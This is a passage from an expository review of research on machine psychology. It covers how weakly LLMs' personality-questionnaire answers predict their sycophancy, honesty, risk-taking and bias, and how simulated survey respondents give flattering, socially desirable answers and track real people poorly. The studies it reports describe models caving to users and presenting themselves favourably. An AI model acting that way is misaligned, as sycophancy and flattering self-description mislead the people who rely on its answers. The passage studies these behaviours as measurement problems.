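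One objection is that broad traits predict single actions weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, testing 11 models on four tasks covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. For the card game, a Big Five item might ask whether the respondent is cautious, while the specific item asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

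When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Of the 88 Big Five correlations, only one was significant in the expected direction.

Even allowing for how weakly broad traits predict behaviour in people, the Big Five did worse in these models than the human benchmark would lead one to expect. Each correlation was based on about 54 observations. Assuming independent observations, roughly 27 of the 88 correlations should have been significant in the expected direction if every true correlation were 0.20. Even true correlations of 0.10 should have produced about nine.

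Both studies relied largely on differences between runs of the same model, produced by varying settings such as the temperature and system prompt. Questionnaire scores could still predict differences between models even if the correlation within each model were near zero. If one model always scored 4.5 on agreeableness and always gave in to users, while another always scored 3 and never did, the scores would perfectly distinguish the two. But runs of either model alone would show no correlation, because neither its score nor its behaviour would vary. The studies of reference letters and housing advice did compare models with one another, and the scores predicted behaviour poorly there too.

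The figure of 0.40 also needs careful interpretation. The specific questions asked about a particular policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and the researchers found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. Unlike the Big Five items, these questions therefore acted partly as instructions.

The average also leaves out implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. A stronger self-reported intention to categorise without bias went with more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. Even so, taking the stated intention as evidence of low bias would lead to the wrong conclusion.

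### Separate conversations and assigned personas

Kocielnik's team then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with matched settings. This is closer to ordinary use, where a conversation rarely includes the model's own questionnaire answers.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
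| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Averaged over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship.

The agreement for sycophancy collapsed mainly because the behaviour changed, with a correlation of −0.02 between the two arrangements. Self-reports were more stable, correlating at 0.59. Having the questionnaire in view had altered how readily models gave in to the user, so the measurement had produced part of the original agreement. Implicit bias, by contrast, hardly depended on the arrangement, with a correlation of 0.98.

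Giving the models personas did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it. The team used 30 character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable in the earlier study, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, while sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

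Personality instructions can nevertheless change behaviour. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers measured each model's Big Five profile, then compared games with and without that model's scores in the prompt. Including the scores raised cooperation in all three models. When the researchers set one trait at a time to 1 or 5, agreeableness had the greatest effect.

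This is good evidence that a description of personality can steer a model, but weak evidence that the questionnaire had measured a disposition the model already had. GPT-5's profile was largely flattering, with an agreeableness score of 4.27 against a human average of 3.66. If that score already described how GPT-5 acts, repeating it in the prompt should have made little difference. The three models also had almost identical agreeableness scores, between 4.24 and 4.27, yet the later models cooperated more selectively and the earlier ones were easier to exploit.

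The contrast with the sycophancy result may come from the tasks. The link between "agreeable" and "cooperate" is obvious from the words alone, but a moral dilemma contains no cue that an agreeable character would change its answer. Neither study tested this explanation.

### What machine psychology can observe directly

Researchers who want to know how a model acts can observe its choices instead of asking about its character, so they don't have to assume that a self-description corresponds to a trait. Salecha's study partly does this by treating questionnaire answers as behaviour and measuring how they change with the situation, so its main finding stands even if the models have no personality. Questionnaires remain suitable for studying self-presentation or checking whether a persona has changed how a model describes itself.

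When the aim is to predict behaviour, Kocielnik's team recommends asking about the specific behaviour and keeping the questions and the task in separate conversations. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* recommends tasks that are close to real use and based on psychological theory, so that they cover the important parts of a construct. A hiring audit, for example, would examine the letters a model writes, using the theory of sexism to guide what to look for.

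Choice tasks are also hard to interpret. The number of cards a model turns over may depend on how it reads the rules rather than on its taste for risk. A model may also recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma as easily as a personality test. In the sycophancy results, the same models behaved differently depending on whether a questionnaire came before the task. Researchers would need to find the same behaviour in several settings, including some in which nothing suggests a test, before attributing a disposition to a model.

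## What the bias means for simulated survey respondents

Researchers can ask a model to describe itself or to answer a survey as somebody else. In the second case, the model is a simulated respondent, which takes the place of a human participant. Researchers often call a group of these respondents a silicon sample. The prompt usually describes a person by age, gender, political party and similar attributes. If it contains a real person's interview or earlier survey answers, researchers call the simulation a digital twin.

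Salecha's experiment tested only the first use, because it gave the models a questionnaire without a character to play, but Salecha and colleagues extend their warning to simulated survey takers. That extension needs separate evidence, since an instruction to answer as an anxious student could outweigh a model's tendency to give socially approved answers. O'Malley's models still shifted their answers when responding as a random member of the public, but that persona specifies almost nothing about the respondent.

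### Matching a survey and matching behaviour

People also describe themselves too favorably in surveys, so a researcher who simulates a sample has to decide whether it should reproduce people's survey answers or their actual behavior.

Suppose five people rate themselves from 1 to 5 on the statement "I keep my promises". Accurate ratings, based on a record of their conduct, would be 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. In the survey, everyone rates themselves one point too high except the last person, who is already at the top of the scale.

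| | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 1.04 |
| Survey | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 0.56 |

If five people rate how well they keep their promises at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 in a survey, but accurate ratings would be 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, a simulated sample that matches the survey overstates how well they keep their promises. A researcher who checked a sample with the accurate ratings against the survey would conclude that it was biased downwards. Someone forecasting a poll needs simulated respondents who give the answers people would give in the poll, while someone estimating how much people drink needs answers that reflect what they actually drink.

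If everyone's rating rose by exactly one point with no upper limit, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would every correlation with another variable. The limit removes the difference between the fourth and fifth person, so the survey ratings correlate with the accurate ones at 0.94 instead of 1. The loss grows as more people reach the top, and if everyone answered 5, there would be no variation left to correlate.

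A shift that differs between people can create correlations as well as weaken them. Let $x$ and $y$ be a person's accurate answers to two questions, and let $s$ be the amount that this person adds to both. If $s$ is unrelated to $x$ and $y$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x+s,\;y+s) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y) + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

Two unrelated answers that each have a variance of 1 would correlate at 0.33 if the bias added the same shift to both and that shift varied across simulated respondents with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting a constant corrects a shift that is the same for every respondent, but it does not fix correlations distorted by a shift that varies between respondents.

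### Flattery in simulated samples

The short form of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire measures favourable self-presentation directly, with a "Lie" scale of six yes-or-no items. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write descriptions of 826 students at Spanish universities, matched to a real sample in age and gender, and then answer the questionnaire as each student. Lower scores on the Spanish version mean more favourable self-presentation. Real students averaged 3.29 out of 6 and simulated students averaged 0.61, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations of the real students' scores.

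Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.03 on the same version, so playing a student made its answers more flattering. The simulated scores were also so close to the end of the scale that they hardly varied, and Cronbach's alpha for the Lie scale was only 0.13.

However, the simulated students scored lower than real students on extraversion (2.21 against 4.56) and higher on neuroticism (3.28 against 2.52), the opposite of the flattering shift in Salecha's study. These scores may partly reflect the descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote itself. Models' descriptions can be badly skewed. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models invent people to fit the simulated students' questionnaire answers. About 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were white, and about 0.1% were conservative.

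Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested political and social attitudes. They drew 5,441 profiles from the distributions of eight attributes in the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of American political attitudes. Three models answered ten of its questions as these people, and for nine questions the researchers classified one end of the answer scale as socially desirable. They measured the desirability gap on each question as

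$$D = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{human}}}{Z}$$

For questions with unordered options, $S$ is the share of respondents who choose the desirable answer and $Z$ is 1. A gap of 0.2 then means the model chose the desirable answer 20 percentage points more often than people did. For ordered options, $S$ is the mean answer and $Z$ is the range of the scale.

The average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model's gap is low partly because its errors cancel out. For example, it supported gay marriage less often than the human respondents but leaned towards the desirable answer on racial diversity.

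The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the gap may partly measure political bias. Left and right differ only weakly on two questions, which makes those a cleaner test, but GPT-4.1 mini's results on them were mixed, with a gap of 0.30 on drug addiction and −0.05 on gender roles. ANES respondents may also favor approved answers, so a gap of zero would mean only that the model favors them as much as the respondents do.

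Chapala and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by changing the prompt. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reduced the average size of the gap by about a fifth for Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but not for Llama 70B. Reverse-coding the questions did not reduce the gap on average in any of the three models, although it had roughly halved GPT-4's shift in Salecha's study.

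In another prompt, Chapala and colleagues asked the respondent to answer sincerely and assured it that nobody would judge the answers. Survey researchers use such wording to make people more candid, but here it widened GPT-4.1 mini's gap by 0.065. If the model gave socially desirable answers because it expected to be judged, the assurance should have narrowed the gap. Chapala and colleagues suggest that telling a model to be sincere may make the evaluation more salient, but their experiment did not test this.

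### Survey methods that reduce flattery in people

Social scientists can also use factorial survey experiments to reduce the effect of people's wish to look good. Respondents rate short descriptions of people or situations, called vignettes, in which several attributes vary at random. For example, a landlord might rate how likely they are to invite different applicants, some of them trans, to view a flat, without answering a direct question about trans people. A regression then estimates how much each attribute changed the ratings.

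In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with about 500 people each and gave the same vignettes to 11 open models without assigning them personas. In the housing experiment, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. In the hiring experiment, gender and race had no significant effect on people's ratings, but the models tended to prefer women, and the Llama and Mistral models tended to prefer African American applicants to white ones.

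The same models still produced stereotypes in other tasks. In a multiple-choice test, they tended to pick the stereotyped answer when the text gave too little information to decide. They also continued texts about African Americans in more toxic language than texts about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues hypothesise that words such as "trans" trigger approved answers that models learn after pretraining. The change between the two versions of Llama 70B fits this hypothesis, but Mistral 7B favoured trans women both before tuning (by 0.17 points) and after it (by 0.15).

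These results make it harder to validate a simulated sample against human data. Vignettes bring people's answers closer to their actual attitudes, but the models' answers apparently remain socially desirable. A simulated sample may therefore match human data best on direct survey questions, where people also flatter themselves, and worst on methods that measure attitudes more accurately.

### Accuracy and the commonest answer

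The most favourable evidence on simulated respondents comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Models then used the transcripts to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each participant. According to *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the paper found that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

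A revised version of Park's study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, makes it possible to see what such a percentage contains.

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participant two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

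A baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone achieves 75% of retest accuracy with no knowledge of the individual. Adding demographics, the usual basis of a silicon sample, raised that figure by only about one point. The interviews and surveys contained useful information about individuals, since together they closed two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and retest accuracy. The researchers had removed questions that overlapped with this material, so the model could not look up the answers.

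Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans to build digital twins, and called their first results promising. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, rescored the twins and compared them with the average answer of the other participants, a prediction that ignores the individual. The twins scored 72.7 out of 100 for accuracy, the average answer scored 75.6, and the participants' own retest scored 81.6. The average answer also beat the models in three other datasets.

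To find out whether the models could tell people apart, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human average for each question from both the human and the predicted answers. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ the model's prediction and $\bar z_i$ the human average for that question, the score is

$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\;\hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\right)$$

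A model that predicts the human average for everybody scores zero on this measure. Across the four datasets, the models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation. For Toubia's twins the figure was 5.3%, whereas a perfect predictor could explain 61.2%, judging by the participants' retest answers. An earlier version of the paper gave 3% for its main dataset and a maximum of 54%, but the current version replaces both figures.

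*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similarly weak result, an average correlation of 0.20 (4% of the variance) between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. The twins' answers were only modestly more accurate than those the model gave without personal information.

Social desirability bias does not explain most of this failure. If a model raised everyone's answer to a question by the same amount, a researcher could remove the error by subtracting the model's average for that question from its predictions. When Ahn and colleagues did this in one dataset, the explained variation rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

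The larger problem is that people's answers depend on the particular question. In Toubia's data, participants' general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4% of the variation around the question averages. Stable reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8%, and the rest was noise. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific reactions, whereas a participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Models can often reproduce a trait score assigned in a prompt, but knowing that someone is conscientious is not enough to predict how they will answer each question.

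This also helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on social issues, which overlap in subject with the General Social Survey. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did much better on ten policy questions than on the others. Park and colleagues also used a much newer model than those in the four datasets, but with demographics alone it barely beat always guessing the most common answer, so the additional information about each person seems to matter more than the newer model.

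Models that predict something close to the average for everyone also produce samples with too little variation. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of the models' answers was typically 50–65% of the human one. A narrow spread is therefore not enough to show social desirability bias in simulated respondents, even though that bias also narrows the spread when it pushes answers toward the end of a scale.

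### Relations between traits

Researchers who use simulated samples to develop a questionnaire need accurate correlations between scales, even if they do not need to predict individuals. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them answer nine other psychological scales as those people. The simulated correlations between scales closely followed the pattern in the human data, with an $R^2$ above 0.88. If this figure is a squared correlation, it shows that the simulated correlations tended to be stronger where the human ones were stronger, but it would be just as high if every simulated correlation were twice the human one.

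Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, found much poorer agreement. They compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 simulated students from GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt for the first sample specified only an Italian university student, while the prompt for the second included attributes such as age, gender, field of study and housing. The correlations among the Big Five traits resembled the human ones only modestly in the first sample ($r$ = 0.37) and hardly at all in the second ($r$ = 0.08). Five traits yield only ten correlations, so both figures are imprecise.

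Both simulated samples scored higher than the real students on three desirable traits (agreeableness, extraversion and openness) but lower on a fourth, conscientiousness. Adding personal details made the simulated answers vary more, but still less than the human answers.

The two studies gave their models very different information. Liu and colleagues supplied each person's actual personality answers, which already contain much of the structure the model has to reproduce. Carpi and De Vincenzo supplied at most a demographic description, so the model had to generate the personality itself.

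*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) tested both kinds of information. GPT-4o answered a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs as each of 177 participants, with or without their Big Five scores. Adding the scores made the spread of answers much more realistic but improved the averages only slightly and the match with individuals only modestly.

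### Choices with money at stake

Most of these comparisons use survey answers as the standard, so they cannot show whether simulated respondents behave like people. Park and colleagues also had their participants play economic games for real money, including the dictator game, which Eichstaedt had suggested as an alternative to questionnaires. Interview and survey data did not make the simulated respondents more accurate in these games. Their average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games.

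The simulated players also made choices closer to those that maximise earnings than real people did. In the dictator game, that choice is to keep all the money, which makes a poor impression. A researcher who measured social desirability bias in a simulated sample's questionnaire answers and corrected the game results for it would have moved them further from real people's choices.
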